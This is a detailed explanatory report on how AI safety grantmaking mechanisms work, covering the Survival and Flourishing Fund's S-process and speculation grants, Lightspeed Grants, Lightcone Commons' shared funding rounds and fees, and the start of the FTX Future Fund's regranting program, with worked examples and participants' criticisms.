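| Main Track | 6 | $6–12 million | $14.97 million |
| Freedom Track | 3 | $2–4 million | $13.99 million |
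| Fairness Track | 3 | $2–4 million | $1.80 million |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | simulated | none given | $3.58 million |

The three Freedom Track recommenders directed about $4.7 million each, compared with $2.5 million each on the Main Track and $600,000 on the Fairness Track. At least $2.2 million of the Freedom Track's money must have gone to applicants who hadn't asked that track to consider them, because those who had asked received only $11.8 million from all sources. SFF said recommenders had crossed track boundaries so often that the divisions meant less. Tallinn's trust in particular recommenders probably influenced the allocations more than the planned budgets did.

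The Synthetic Mean Recommender is a simulated recommender that uses an average of everyone's curves, weighted to give each person equal influence. It partly offsets the champion rule by helping projects that many recommenders like but few rank at the top. FAR AI, an AI safety research organisation, received $676,000 of its $919,000 this way. But the simulated recommender directed only about a tenth of the money. About a third of the grants in the published results came entirely from one track, with nothing from the simulated recommender. AI Safety Camp, a training program, received its entire $200,000 from the Freedom Track. SFF publishes totals by track, so outsiders can't tell whether AI Safety Camp had one champion or three.

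SFF can distribute more in a round than it estimates. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, every round from 2019 to 2024 distributed at least as much as the fund had estimated, and several distributed more. In the first half of 2023, for example, SFF gave out $21 million after estimating $10 million.

SFF's quality bar may have risen even as its budget grew. In 2021, Mowshowitz could fund everything he thought was good enough. In 2024 he had too little even for the projects he was most enthusiastic about, and in 2026 he would have been happy to see his choices get vastly more than the round could offer. If he is right, good applications grew faster than the budget. However, he is only one recommender, and he was encouraging donors to give more when he wrote about the 2026 round.

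### Matching pledges and the plan for 2026

In 2025, SFF also began offering some of its money as matching pledges, which a charity receives only if other donors give too. The matching rate is the number of dollars SFF gives for each dollar from other donors. For a charity to receive all of a $100,000 pledge, other donors have to give $200,000 at a rate of 0.5, or about $33,000 at a rate of 3. Matching pledges made up $9.7 million, or 28%, of the 2025 recommendations. They also made up $1.4 million of the $1.6 million recommended for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations.

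Applicants who accepted a pledge received a boost in the software's calculations, to reflect the outside donations the pledge was meant to attract. The boost makes sense if those donations are new. If the charity would have raised the money anyway, the pledge has added nothing, and if donors moved their gifts from another AI safety group, that group's loss offsets most of the gain.

For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million. It allotted $14 million to $28 million to the three tracks and the rest to three theme rounds, on climate change, animal welfare and "human self-enhancement and empowerment". The last theme includes research on raising human intelligence so that people can keep pace with AI. Each theme round had its own recommenders and a budget of $2 million to $4 million. SFF wanted to use these rounds to fund work that earlier rounds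 had tended not to support. It expected to announce the main recommendations in September 2026 and those for the theme rounds by the end of November.

### Two hundred applications in thirty hours

SFF expected each recommender in the 2026 main round to spend about 30 hours on it. There were roughly 200 applications, up from about 120 the year before, so each recommender had an average of about nine minutes per application. If the meetings took as long as in 2024 and counted towards the 30 hours, that average fell to five or six minutes.

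Mowshowitz already knew the process and many of the applicants, and he has consistently spent more than 30 hours on a round, sometimes several times that. In 2026 he still felt "starved for time". He wrote that nobody could keep so many applications in mind at once and that the process "was clearly breaking down". Recommenders also had to review all the applications several times, which he thought achieved little.

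Another 2026 recommender, whom Mowshowitz calls Zack, gave a harsher account in *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026). SFF asked recommenders to spend one hour looking at the top of each of 150 to 200 applications and score their interest from 0 to 4. That allows 18 to 24 seconds per application. Zack thought he hadn't read any application in full, because they were so long, and said recommenders often worked from AI summaries.

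Ethan, who runs SFF's operating company, Survival and Flourishing Corp, replied that recommenders had to skim all 200 applications but form opinions on only 50. The software let them mark projects that interested them and claim some for closer investigation. Even without the meetings, 30 hours spread over 50 applications is only 36 minutes each.

How well the recommenders divided the work therefore matters a great deal. At 30 hours each, the 12 recommenders had 360 hours in total, or 1.8 hours per application if they duplicated no work. That is about half the time the Long-Term Future Fund had per application, although SFF's average grant in 2025, close to $400,000, was roughly nine times as large. The evaluators who award speculation grants had at least looked at nearly all of SFF's applications beforehand. But Zack thought the recommenders divided the work poorly, and Mowshowitz's complaint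 about having to go through every application suggests the same.

### Zack's other criticisms

Some of Zack's complaints were about software that lost his edits or made applications hard to navigate. Ethan found four cases in the edit log where the software had reverted or cut short one of Zack's notes, and he offered to help restore the notes. Problems like these waste time, but SFF can fix them without changing how it makes decisions.

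Mistakes in the curves are more serious, because the software calculates grants directly from the curves. Zack described an experienced recommender whose curves at first fell to zero by $1.7 million for every applicant. When Zack objected, the recommender changed some of them. Someone from the same round replied that the curves might have been theirs and had made more sense in context, but endorsed the rest of the post. Zack suspected most errors were subtler. He also thought most recommenders didn't understand how matching pledges affected the results, because SFF explained the details only at the very end, and he expected that several had left the settings at their defaults.

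Zack also argued that recommenders paid too little attention to how soon applicants would run out of money and to what other funders would do. Good Ventures, the foundation that provides much of Coefficient Giving's money, is often happy for other donors to skip organisations it already funds in full and instead support good projects it won't fund.

Zack called SFF's application form exceptionally long and thought it put off some promising projects, though a commenter used to applying to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) found it much easier than the NIH's. Ethan defended the length, arguing that a shorter form would attract more low-effort applications, which would compete for the recommenders' attention. Recommenders were already short of time, so this would be a real problem, but a long form can also deter good applicants who are busy.

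Zack still thought SFF did much more good than harm, and he guessed that it achieved more than half of what a better system could with the same budget. His estimate was partly a guess because Tallinn hadn't yet decided the 2026 grants. If the true figure is only a little over half, fixing the process could be worth almost as much as doubling the budget. Mowshowitz replied that Zack's specific criticisms were valid but that his own view of SFF was still positive.

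### Is the S-process itself the problem?

Zack mostly blamed SFF's execution. In a companion post, *Considerations against s-process philanthropy*, he wasn't sure whether the S-process or an ordinary foundation was better, but listed several things foundations can do more easily. A foundation can assign someone to follow a grantee for years, promise future support, or offer money on condition that the grantee changes its plans. SFF's recommenders serve for one round and can't commit the next group to anything.

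SFF has some institutional knowledge, although Zack said it had none. A commenter on his post pointed out that three to six recommenders usually return each year, and that SFF also has permanent staff and a steady group of 30 to 40 people who evaluate applications before the rounds. Another commenter argued that temporary recommenders can't decide that a project should exist and then look for someone to run it. That is true of the S-process, but since 2024 SFF has also had an Initiative Committee that makes grants without waiting for applications.

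Zack and Habryka disagreed about how competition affects recommenders' honesty. Zack argued that recommenders competing for a donor's money will tell him what he wants to hear and recommend projects he will like. Habryka replied that competition also gives people with different views a reason to criticise each other's choices, whereas a foundation's employees share a reputation and tend to present a united front.

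Habryka's argument seems stronger when recommenders disagree about a project, because Tallinn then hears both sides. It is weaker when they share a blind spot, or when they all know what he wants to hear. Recommenders who hope to influence the grants have a lot at stake, because Tallinn decides how much money they can direct. In 2025, he gave the average Freedom Track recommender nearly eight times as much to direct as the average Fairness Track recommender.

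## Speculation grants: money advanced before the round decides

An S-process round takes six to eight months, and an applicant may run out of money before it ends. SFF therefore gives about 40 people, called speculators, budgets for approving speculation grants, which are advances on the round.

A speculator can approve a grant alone, though the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) expects them to tell the other speculators. According to *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*, approval can come within a week of the request, but there is no fixed deadline. Oliver Habryka, a speculator who designed the program with Andrew Critch, defended it in the forum discussion *I’m interested to know why we haven’t seen Lightspeed Grants again?*. He called speculation grants "by far the fastest grant-decision mechanism" he knew of, because they let a large group of people make grants unilaterally.

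Applicants get money sooner, but they still have to submit the full application at the start, since the recommenders will need it later. A speculator's budget is a spreadsheet entry showing how much SFF plans to spend on that person's suggestions, and speculators never receive the money themselves.

### What the grantee receives

Suppose a speculator advances $50,000 to a research group in March, and in September the round recommends $200,000 for the group. The group then receives another $150,000, so it gets the same total as if it had waited. If the round recommends only $30,000, the group receives nothing more but keeps the whole $50,000. SFF doesn't subtract the extra $20,000 from a later round.

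If the advance is Y and the round recommends Z, the later payment is Z − Y, or zero if Y is larger. The grantee's total is therefore the larger of Y and Z. Applicants can't lose money by accepting an advance, though SFF warns that a poor evaluation afterwards can hurt their reputation and the speculator's.

SFF also applied this rule to money recommended by another funder. Lightspeed Grants recommended sums for some organisations that had already received speculation grants, and SFF counted those grants towards the recommended sums.

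When an advance turns out larger than the recommendation, Tallinn pays the difference. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) reports a total of $34.92 million, of which the round recommended $34.33 million. The other $590,000, about 1.7% of the total, had been paid out in excess advances.

Most of the excess probably went to applicants who got nothing from the round. There were about 120 applications that year and the average grant was close to $400,000, which implies nearly 90 grants and about 30 unsuccessful applications. The excess averages about $20,000 for each of those 30.

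That is a low price for speed, but perhaps only because many advances were small. An organisation that gets $10,000 early and $390,000 after the round adds nothing to the excess, but it waits months for 97.5% of its money.

### What happens to the speculator's budget

SFF immediately subtracts each grant from the speculator's budget. It also records an impact future, whose value, like that of a stock future, depends on later events. After the next round, SFF settles it by adding to the speculator's budget, and adds more if the recommenders thought highly of the grant.

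To value the grant, SFF runs the S-process software in a special mode, using the recommenders' marginal value functions. The software compares every dollar with the most valuable dollar Tallinn gives in the round, called the first dollar, which counts as $1. If the dollars in a $50,000 grant are on average 66% as valuable as the first dollar, the grant has a first-dollar value of $33,000.

SFF then adds up the first-dollar values of all the speculation grants it is settling. Tallinn chooses a settlement budget, which is the total that SFF will add to speculators' budgets. Dividing the settlement budget by the total first-dollar value gives a factor that applies to every grant:

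settlement value = first-dollar value × (settlement budget ÷ total first-dollar value of all grants settled)

new budget = old budget − grant + settlement value

In SFF's example, a speculator called Alice starts with $200,000 and recommends $50,000 for the Beta Institute. The grant's first-dollar value is later found to be $33,000. Tallinn sets the settlement budget at three times the total first-dollar value, so Alice's grant settles at 3 × $33,000 = $99,000. Her new budget is $200,000 − $50,000 + $99,000 = $249,000.

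Alice breaks even when the settlement value equals the $50,000 she spent. With a factor of 3, she needs a first-dollar value of $50,000 ÷ 3, or about $16,700. Her budget can therefore grow even if the recommenders think her grant was worth less than half as much per dollar as the best grant in the round, though a lower factor makes this much harder.

| First-dollar value of Alice's $50,000 grant | Her new budget with a factor of 3 | Her new budget with a factor of 1.5 |
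|---|---|---|
| $0 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| $16,667 | $200,000 | $175,000 |
| $33,000 | $249,000 | $199,500 |
| $45,000 | $285,000 | $217,500 |

The factor of 3 in SFF's example is generous. If Alice's grant is typical, every $50,000 that speculators spend brings back $99,000, and the program nearly doubles in one round. To keep the program the same size, Tallinn would have to set the settlement budget equal to the total speculators granted. If that total is G and the total first-dollar value is F, the factor is G ÷ F. A grant then breaks even if its first-dollar value per dollar is F ÷ G, the average for all the grants.

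So in a program of constant size, a speculator's budget grows only if their grants are better than the average speculator's. If the other speculators choose better grants, F rises and the factor falls, so Alice's settlement shrinks even if no one thinks less of the Beta Institute.

The program started with $4 million. It later had about 20 speculators and $10 million, and by February 2025 it had about 40 speculators and $20 million. The average budget per speculator was about $500,000 at both later points, so the last doubling came from adding speculators. This growth suggests that Tallinn, who decides how much to add, was satisfied with the program, but it is weak evidence that the grants were good because he could expand it for other reasons.

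### Betting on the next recommenders

A speculator who wants a larger budget has to predict what the next recommenders will like. The grant's results matter much less, because it has produced few by the time SFF settles it. In the 2026 main round, speculators could approve grants until 6 May, and SFF planned to announce its recommendations in September. Most organisations receive the money within a month of approval, so a project approved in May would have had about three months to produce results before the announcement.

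The Survival and Flourishing Fund generally doesn't track grantees after a grant, and each impact future settles only once. If recommenders dismiss a project that turns out to be a major success two years later, the speculator who backed it has still lost part of their budget. This rule is awkward for a funder that believes in hits-based giving. Funders could instead reward people years later for backing a big success, but Zvi Mowshowitz, a recommender and speculator, found little enthusiasm for doing that on the scale needed.

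A second opinion within months is still more feedback than most grantmakers in this field get. Its value depends on how carefully the recommenders look, and they are short of time. Some recommenders return from year to year, but speculators don't know who the next ones will be, so a speculator with unusual taste can't count on finding a recommender who shares it.

The settlement formula also does not depend on whether the applicant needed the money early. Suppose Alice can fund either a well-known organisation with a year's savings or a new group that will close in June. If she expects the recommenders to value both equally, either grant has the same expected effect on her budget, although the advance makes much more difference to the new group. If the well-known organisation is slightly safer, funding it is better for her budget, even though her grant achieves little because the round would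 have funded it anyway.

Speculators can also gain by waiting. SFF accepts grants for the current round until two weeks after the application deadline, and says speculators may wait until then to compare all the applicants. A speculator who approves a grant in November has fewer applications to compare it with and ties up that part of their budget for longer. SFF tells applicants that their chances are generally best while a round is open. An organisation that runs out of money between rounds therefore applies when speculators are less likely to approve a grant.

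The formula also favours small grants, because marginal value functions normally slope down. Suppose the recommenders' combined curve for a project falls in a straight line from $1 to zero over $200,000. The first $50,000 then has a first-dollar value of $43,750, and the next $50,000 has one of $31,250. With a factor of 1.5, they settle at about $65,600 and $46,900. The speculator therefore gains about $15,600 by giving $50,000, but only about $12,500 by giving $100,000. This works well for an applicant who only needs enough money to last until the round ends, but less well for one who needs to promise a new employee a year's salary.

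Some speculators are also recommenders and could raise the value of their own grants. To limit this, SFF excludes a recommender's own valuations when it settles that person's impact futures. The recommender can still influence colleagues by arguing for the project in meetings.

If a settlement value can't fall below zero, a speculator loses no more by funding a harmful project than by funding a useless one. For example, a $50,000 grant might have an even chance of getting a first-dollar value of $45,000 or of being judged harmful and settling at zero. With a factor of 3, its expected settlement value is $67,500, so making the grant would increase the speculator's budget on average, even if the harm would far outweigh the benefit.

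These incentives affect only speculators who want larger budgets. SFF says that Alice may spend some or all of her money on things the recommenders are unlikely to value. But if she makes $50,000 grants that all settle at zero, she will run out after four, unless Tallinn tops up her budget. Speculators who agree with the recommenders will have more to spend, so over several rounds the program's money will tend to move towards people whose judgement resembles the recommenders', even if nobody is trying to please them.

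### From emergency money to an entry requirement

Speculation grants began as an option for applicants who couldn't wait for a round to decide. These applicants sent the Survival and Flourishing Fund a form in addition to the usual application. Mowshowitz didn't encounter speculation grants when he was a recommender in 2021.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* required every applicant to request a speculation grant for the first time, and described winning one as a prerequisite for taking part in the round. According to Mowshowitz, an application needed at least $10,000 in speculation grants to go forward. Applicants had to complete three forms that year, but by 2025 the main application included the request automatically.

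An organisation seeking $400,000 can't do much with a $10,000 speculation grant. The main benefit is that the recommenders have to look at its application, so speculators now decide whether a project is considered as well as whether it gets money early.

SFF told speculators that this called for "no drastic conceptual changes" and that they should go on funding organisations they found valuable. The *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* repeats the advice. But before 2024, a speculator could reasonably pass over a good project that wasn't urgent, because the recommenders would consider it anyway. Doing so today may keep the project out of the round, and there is now only one main round a year. Speculators therefore have to change how they use their budgets, by also approving good projects that don't need the money early.

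The settlement formula doesn't suit this new job well. An entry requirement should let in some long shots, because the recommenders can still refuse them. Suppose a speculator gives $10,000 to a project that will get a first-dollar value of $9,000 if the recommenders like it and nothing if they don't. To break even, the speculator needs the chance that they will like it to be at least 74% with a factor of 1.5, or 37% with a factor of 3. A project with a 20% chance of receiving a large grant might well deserve a few minutes of the recommenders' time, but a speculator trying to increase their budget wouldn't fund it.

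Speculators have $20 million between them, enough to give $10,000 to each of 2,000 applications, ten times the number in the 2026 main round. Their grants are limited by how many projects they think deserve the money and how many applications the recommenders can handle, rather than by a lack of funds.

SFF gives no feedback to applicants it doesn't recommend, so they can do little to find out whether several speculators rejected their project or nobody looked at it closely. Tallinn or one of SFF's advisers chooses the speculators, who may remain anonymous. By February 2025, 18 of the roughly 40 had let SFF publish their names, and only six of those gave an email address.

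### What "over 95%" measures

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) wrote in its 2026 announcement that "over 95% of applications evaluated in past rounds received a Speculation Grant". This figure covers only applications that were evaluated, so it does not show an applicant's chances of receiving a grant. Granted AI, a website that lists funding opportunities, nevertheless told its readers that SFF awards speculation grants automatically to over 95% of applicants.

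The figure covers only applications that had reached the recommenders. Applications normally reach them through a speculation grant, so the percentage would be high however many applicants the speculators turned down. Suppose 1,000 organisations apply, speculators fund 200 of them, and recommenders add 8 others. Of the 208 applications evaluated, 96% have speculation grants, but only 20% of all applicants received one. If 220 organisations had applied instead, the 96% would be unchanged, but 91% of applicants would have received a speculation grant.

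Few applications are evaluated without a speculation grant. Recommenders can "whitelist" an application that has none, adding it to the round, if it arrived before SFF's deadline. If 95% of evaluated applications have speculation grants, whitelisting and any other exceptions account for at most 10 in a round of 200.

### Does the filter improve the round?

Mowshowitz thought the new requirement had greatly raised the average quality of the applications he saw in 2024. He called it "a strong quality filter", and as a speculator he also sees applications that don't get through. He said it was only one reason for the improvement since 2021, so speculators can't be credited with all of it.

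His judgement is good evidence that speculators remove many weak applications, but weaker evidence about how many good ones they miss, because a filter can raise the average while throwing out some of the best projects. Finding out how often that happens would require evaluating a sample of the rejected applications as carefully as the others.

The filter saves recommenders a lot of time, though Mowshowitz still compared the job to blitz chess. He felt most confident when someone he trusted was involved in a project or vouched for it, or when he could verify an impressive achievement. He admitted that this put outsiders at a disadvantage and that his attempts to correct for it were probably not enough.

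Requiring a speculation grant could reduce or increase this disadvantage. An outsider has to convince only one of about 40 speculators, who together know far more people and subjects than 12 recommenders do. But SFF picks the speculators because it trusts them, and many are established figures in AI safety, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. An applicant unknown to all of them now has to get past two groups of busy people who may rely on personal connections.

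### Why Habryka dropped the requirement

Habryka helped design speculation grants, but he left the entry requirement out of his own platform, *Lightcone Commons*. According to its announcement, evaluators will consider projects on the same basis whether or not they have a speculation grant. Habryka gave little explanation beyond listing the requirement among several "non-core parts" of SFF's process that he was dissatisfied with and wanted to redesign.

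A commenter objected that SFF's recommenders could already whitelist applications. Habryka welcomed this as an apparently recent change, but said he still wouldn't have told anyone that a speculation grant was "optional in any meaningful way". He did soften his original claim that SFF required a speculation grant to consider an application at all, saying instead that applications without one weren't evaluated on the same basis.

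The exception was older than Habryka thought. Under the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 and 2025 announcements, recommenders could evaluate applications that had no speculation grant but didn't have to. Habryka was right about how things work in practice, though. Recommenders already struggling with 200 compulsory applications have little reason to look for more.

Lightcone Commons can more easily do without the requirement because its evaluators may ignore applications outside their expertise, whereas at SFF all 12 recommenders spend some time on each application that gets through. Habryka also kept the original purpose of speculation grants. Individuals on his platform can still advance money to a project immediately, and the next round can pay back their budgets.

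Lightcone's staff still do some screening. They read each application when it arrives and rate it from one to five stars, which the evaluators can see. One commenter asked whether the staff would check only that applications were clear and complete, or would also judge their likely impact before the evaluators saw them. A low rating doesn't exclude anyone, but evaluators can skip applications and may well start with those that have the most stars.

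## Lightspeed Grants and Lightcone Commons: sharing one round among many funders

Lightcone Commons is the second program that Oliver Habryka's organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, has built on the S-process. The first was Lightspeed Grants, which Lightcone ran in 2023 using the software from SFF's rounds. Lightspeed aimed to decide on every application within 60 days, far sooner than an SFF round would.

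Lightspeed changed little apart from the timetable. About five evaluators entered their judgements, and the software divided the money among their choices. For urgent requests, SFF's speculators could use their existing budgets to make what Lightspeed called venture grants.

Lightspeed's round ran at the same time as the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) second round of 2023. The SFF round had six recommenders and two funders, Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. Tallinn was also Lightspeed's main funder, so he could easily have paid for the same work twice. SFF helped prevent this by counting speculation grants towards Lightspeed's recommendations.

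Lightspeed offered $5 million in its first round and hasn't returned as a separate program, probably in part because it overlapped with SFF. The two shared a main donor, software and speculators, so Lightspeed's main advantage was speed. But Habryka already regarded speculation grants as the fastest way to decide on a grant. Lightcone Commons has a more distinct purpose, which is to let donors who disagree share one round.

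### One application for several funders

On its website, Lightcone Commons complains that grant applicants often have to apply to dozens of funders and reframe their project for each. Its own form has four required sections, covering the applicants' current work, their plans for the money, the people involved, and logistical details. Applicants can edit their answers after submitting them. Individuals, companies, and charities can all apply. Lightcone provides fiscal sponsorship for individuals whose work counts as charitable, whereas a lone researcher applying to SFF has to arrange it beforehand.

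Lightcone also imported recent applications from the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund and the website grantmaking.ai. Evaluators can recommend people who never applied, after some basic checks against fraud. Donors with a particular interest can advertise for projects themselves. For example, the research nonprofit Ought sponsors an Epistemics Fund, and applications to it also enter the standard round, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*.

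Applicants give up some privacy in return. Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* says that all funders, evaluators and direct grantors can see an application by default. Any of them may show it to outside referees or reveal publicly that someone applied. Applicants can leave out sensitive details and ask evaluators to contact them instead.

A shared application can also spread one funder's mistake to the others. Applicants whom one funder misjudges can normally try another, who assesses them independently. On the platform, the other funders may read the first funder's notes before forming their own view, and in later rounds evaluators will be able to see earlier comments on organisations that reapply. Shared notes save a lot of duplicated work, but they make it more likely that every funder passes over the same good project.

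Some applicants still can't get money this way. Habryka warned at the launch that sending grants to Russia or India was close to impossible. A researcher in India suggested that Lightcone could pay for research under a commercial contract, which Indian law treats differently from a foreign donation, and Habryka promised to look into it. In November 2026 the advice to applicants still listed both countries.

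### Evaluators who can skip applications

Lightcone Commons drops SFF's requirement to skim every application and doesn't guarantee that any evaluator will investigate a given project. Habryka understood that SFF required at least one recommender to investigate each project. Zvi Mowshowitz, an evaluator for both, planned to leave out anything outside his main interests by default.

Applicants lose little without the skim, since SFF's recommenders had less than half a minute for each application at that stage. Losing the guaranteed investigation matters more, because a project outside every evaluator's field may be reviewed only by Lightcone's staff. The staff give each application a star rating, subject tags and a score from Pangram, a tool for detecting AI-written text. Habryka hopes to attract thousands of applications, which would be too many to guarantee each one a careful review.

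Each evaluator produces a funding order, a list of how they would distribute money if they were the only funder in the round. An evaluator might give the first $80,000 to one project, then divide further money between that project and a second until a third looks equally good. Funding orders work like SFF's marginal value functions, and evaluators likewise don't know in advance how much money they will direct.

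Funders can rank projects, rank evaluators, or do both. A funder might give money to one evaluator, Alice, until her next recommendation looks no better than Bob's, and then support both. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka suggests that donors who don't already trust an evaluator spend about 10 hours reading evaluations and watching debates, and that donors who want to choose projects themselves spend about 50. Donors who bring their own evaluator might need only two or three hours. Because judging evaluators is quicker than judging projects, most donors on the platform will do that, but they will have little evidence to use until an evaluator has a track record.

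### Splitting the cost

Donors to nonprofits have a reason to wait. An early investor in a company gets a larger share for the same money, but an early donor gets nothing extra, and a donor who waits may find that somebody else has paid. Lightcone Commons tries to remove the advantage of waiting by having funders who want the same project split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving away in the round.

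Suppose funder A is giving away $3 million and wants a project to receive up to $100,000. Funder B is giving away $1 million and wants the same project to receive up to $150,000. Both want the first $100,000, so they split it three to one, with A paying $75,000 and B paying $25,000. B then pays the remaining $50,000 alone. The project gets $150,000, and each funder pays $75,000.

B saves $75,000 compared with funding the project alone, and that money goes to the next item in B's funding order. The rule also makes it easy to recalculate everyone's share if a funder joins, leaves or changes their mind.

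Funders can still gain by hiding what they want, as the same example shows.

| What the funders do | A pays | B pays | Project receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | $75,000 | $75,000 | $150,000 |
| A pretends not to want the project | $0 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| A gives only $1 million through the round and the rest elsewhere | $50,000 | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| B pretends to want only $100,000 for it | $75,000 | $25,000 | $100,000 |

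If A expects B to fund the project anyway, A can save $75,000 by pretending not to care about it. A can also save $25,000 by moving most of its giving outside the round, because its share depends only on what it gives through the platform. B has less opportunity to cheat because nobody else will pay for the last $50,000.

Mowshowitz's view that gaming would be obvious seems right for a funder who does it repeatedly, but one who hides its interest in a single project looks just like one who honestly dislikes it. The rule should work well among donors who know each other and plan to take part again, but it will be less reliable if the platform attracts many new donors.

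### No vetoes

A funder or evaluator who thinks a project is dangerous can argue against it but can't block it. Nobody on the platform has the final say that Tallinn has at SFF. Funders control only their own money, so a project needs just one willing funder.

Habryka wants people with very different views to cooperate where they agree, and a veto would let any of them block the others' projects. Lightcone reserves the right not to send a particular grant through its own charity or company, but this may not stop the grant, because the funder could then pay the recipient directly.

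At the end of a round, funders lock in their budgets and funding orders. If one funder changes theirs, the others can respond, and the round closes only when everyone has approved their own final grants. Funders then have two months to pay. If one doesn't, Lightcone permanently bars them and tries to find a replacement. A harsh penalty makes sense because funders rely on each other's promises. If A withdrew after the round closed, the project in the example would be $75,000 short, and B might already have committed the money it saved elsewhere.

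### Direct grants and the cost of waiting

Lightcone planned a round every three months, with applications due two months before each set of recommendations. A commenter on the launch post calculated that applicants would wait two to five months for a decision, and called this slower than other major grantmakers. Habryka replied that later rounds would stay open to applications, unlike the first, so the average wait would be closer to two months. He hoped to move to monthly rounds in early 2027, which he thought would shorten the average wait to two or three weeks.

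For projects that can't wait, a funder can give someone a budget for direct grants, which that person can make alone and immediately. The funder chooses whether to review each grant itself, have Lightcone's staff run through a checklist, or let the money go out as soon as possible.

The next round repays the grantor out of whatever it allocates to the project. If a grantor gives a project $10,000 in November and the January round allocates it $60,000, the first $10,000 goes back into the grantor's budget and the project receives the other $50,000. If the round allocates only $4,000, all of that goes back to the grantor's budget, and the project keeps its original $10,000. If the round allocates nothing, the grantor's budget stays $10,000 lower.

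This works as insurance for the project. Suppose a researcher has to decide in November whether to turn down a job, and has an 80% chance of getting at least $10,000 in January and a 20% chance of getting nothing. A direct grant of $10,000 guarantees the researcher that much. The grantor's budget loses $10,000 one time in five, so the insurance costs $2,000 on average.

Direct grants also remove the usual penalty for giving first. All the funders in a round who want to support a project share its cost, including any part a direct grant covered months earlier. A donor who makes an ordinary gift before the round has no claim to have its cost shared this way.

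SFF's speculation grants leave the project with the same total, but SFF's formula can return much more to the speculator's budget than the speculator spent. On Lightcone Commons, automatic repayment is capped at the amount of the grant, and funders decide whether to add more. Habryka encourages funders to enlarge the budgets of grantors whose grants the evaluators rated highly, and to repay part of any grant that narrowly missed out in the round. Partial repayment should make grantors less afraid of backing borderline projects, but, like speculators, they still do best by backing projects that the round is sure to fund.

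Habryka wants most successful applicants to receive at least some money within one or two weeks of applying. He warned that direct grants would be limited in the first round.

### Paying evaluators a share

Funders pay a 5% fee on top of their grants, with 2% going to the evaluators whose recommendations they follow and 3% to Lightcone. Lightcone charges its 3% even if funders handle the payments themselves, but it charges less to those who give large amounts. By comparison, EA Funds' operations cost about 2% of its grants, though much of its managers' work was unpaid.

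Evaluators can earn a lot from their fee. Lightcone had confirmed seven evaluators for the first round at launch. If funders sent $20 million through those seven and paid the full fee, the evaluators would receive $400,000, or about $57,000 each. A new evaluator needs at least 60 to 80 hours for a first round, so they would earn about $700 to $950 an hour. The Long-Term Future Fund offered its managers $60 an hour. Discounts, extra evaluators and longer hours would reduce the hourly rate. An evaluator who attracted only $100,000 would earn $2,000, or around $30 an hour.

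Paying evaluators well should ease the shortage of evaluators' time that strained the Long-Term Future Fund. It also gives evaluators a reason to explain their choices, because donors are unlikely to follow someone whose reasoning they can't see.

But the fee depends on how much money an evaluator directs, not on how well the grants turn out. Suppose an evaluator has $2 million of excellent recommendations and another $1 million that are barely worth making. The evaluator would lose $20,000 in fees by telling funders to stop at $2 million. This gives evaluators an incentive to lower their standards, even though donors rely on them to say when additional grants are no longer worthwhile. Donors can counter this by comparing evaluators and moving their money in later rounds, but in AI safety they may wait years to learn which grants were good.

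The fee also gives evaluators little reason to look for small projects, even though Habryka argues that many of the most effective grants are small. An evaluator earns $20,000 for directing $1 million to one organisation and the same for dividing it among forty researchers, which takes far more work.

Conflicts of interest are another concern, since evaluators often work in the field they are judging. Two of the first seven evaluators, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, are a co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has relied on grants from SFF. In November, Young (2026) worried in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?* that the field was returning to the freewheeling grantmaking of 2022. He proposed stronger reporting of conflicts, including prediction markets where people could bet on whether an evaluator would fail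 to declare an important one. He also wanted investigative journalists to apply to Lightcone Commons for funding, and asked how funders, including the platform itself, could support scrutiny of their own conduct.

### The first round

Habryka expected funders to give $15 million to $25 million in the first round. His tentative list in July came to about $24.3 million:

| Funder | Planned amount |
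|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10 million, if others gave $10 million |
| Dustin Moskovitz | About $5 million |
| Two anonymous donors | At least $3 million and at least $2 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | About $2 million |
| ARM Fund | About $2 million |
| Two smaller donors | About $300,000 together |

Tallinn and Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for much of Coefficient Giving's work, accounted for about 62% of the total. The round was also more fragile than it appears from the list, because funders could withdraw at any time. If Moskovitz had withdrawn, the remaining funders would have had about $9.3 million, just short of Tallinn's condition, and the round could have lost $15 million instead of $5 million.

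Much of this money would probably have gone to AI safety anyway, through SFF or Coefficient. The platform helps if its evaluators find good projects that those two would have missed or funded later. Moskovitz's share is the most interesting test of this, because outside evaluators can direct his money to projects that Coefficient's staff haven't chosen. He planned to give $10 million over the first year if the first round went well.

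Lightcone aimed to announce the recommendations by about 23 October 2026. By mid-November Lightcone Commons had announced that the grants were settled and had published a report on them, so the round finished on time or at most about three weeks late. The table shows the amounts funders planned in July, and their final contributions may have differed.

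## Regranting: budgets for individuals at the FTX Future Fund and Manifund

In regranting, a project that the regrantor chooses gets the money unless the organisation holding the budget finds a legal problem or a risk of harm. There is no later round in which other evaluators judge the same project, unlike with SFF's speculation grants and the direct grants on Lightcone Commons, which are advances on such a round.

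The FTX Future Fund ran the first large trial of regranting in 2022. Most of its money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023) reports that the fund aimed to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. The fund supported work on AI, pandemic prevention, economic growth and other causes that it considered important for humanity's long-term future.

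### A hundred people with budgets

The FTX Future Fund began with 21 regrantors in late February and had more than 100 by early April. It wanted people with good ideas that its own staff would miss. *Announcing the Future Fund's Regranting Program* said the fund would favour people who couldn't easily get money elsewhere, and that many of the effective altruists it most admired would receive no budget. Anyone could ask for a budget by recommending a grant and filling in a short form.

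More than 50 other people became "grant recommenders". They had no budgets, but staff gave their suggestions some extra weight. The fund assigned people to these roles partly at random, which let it try different versions and helped prevent quarrels over its choices.

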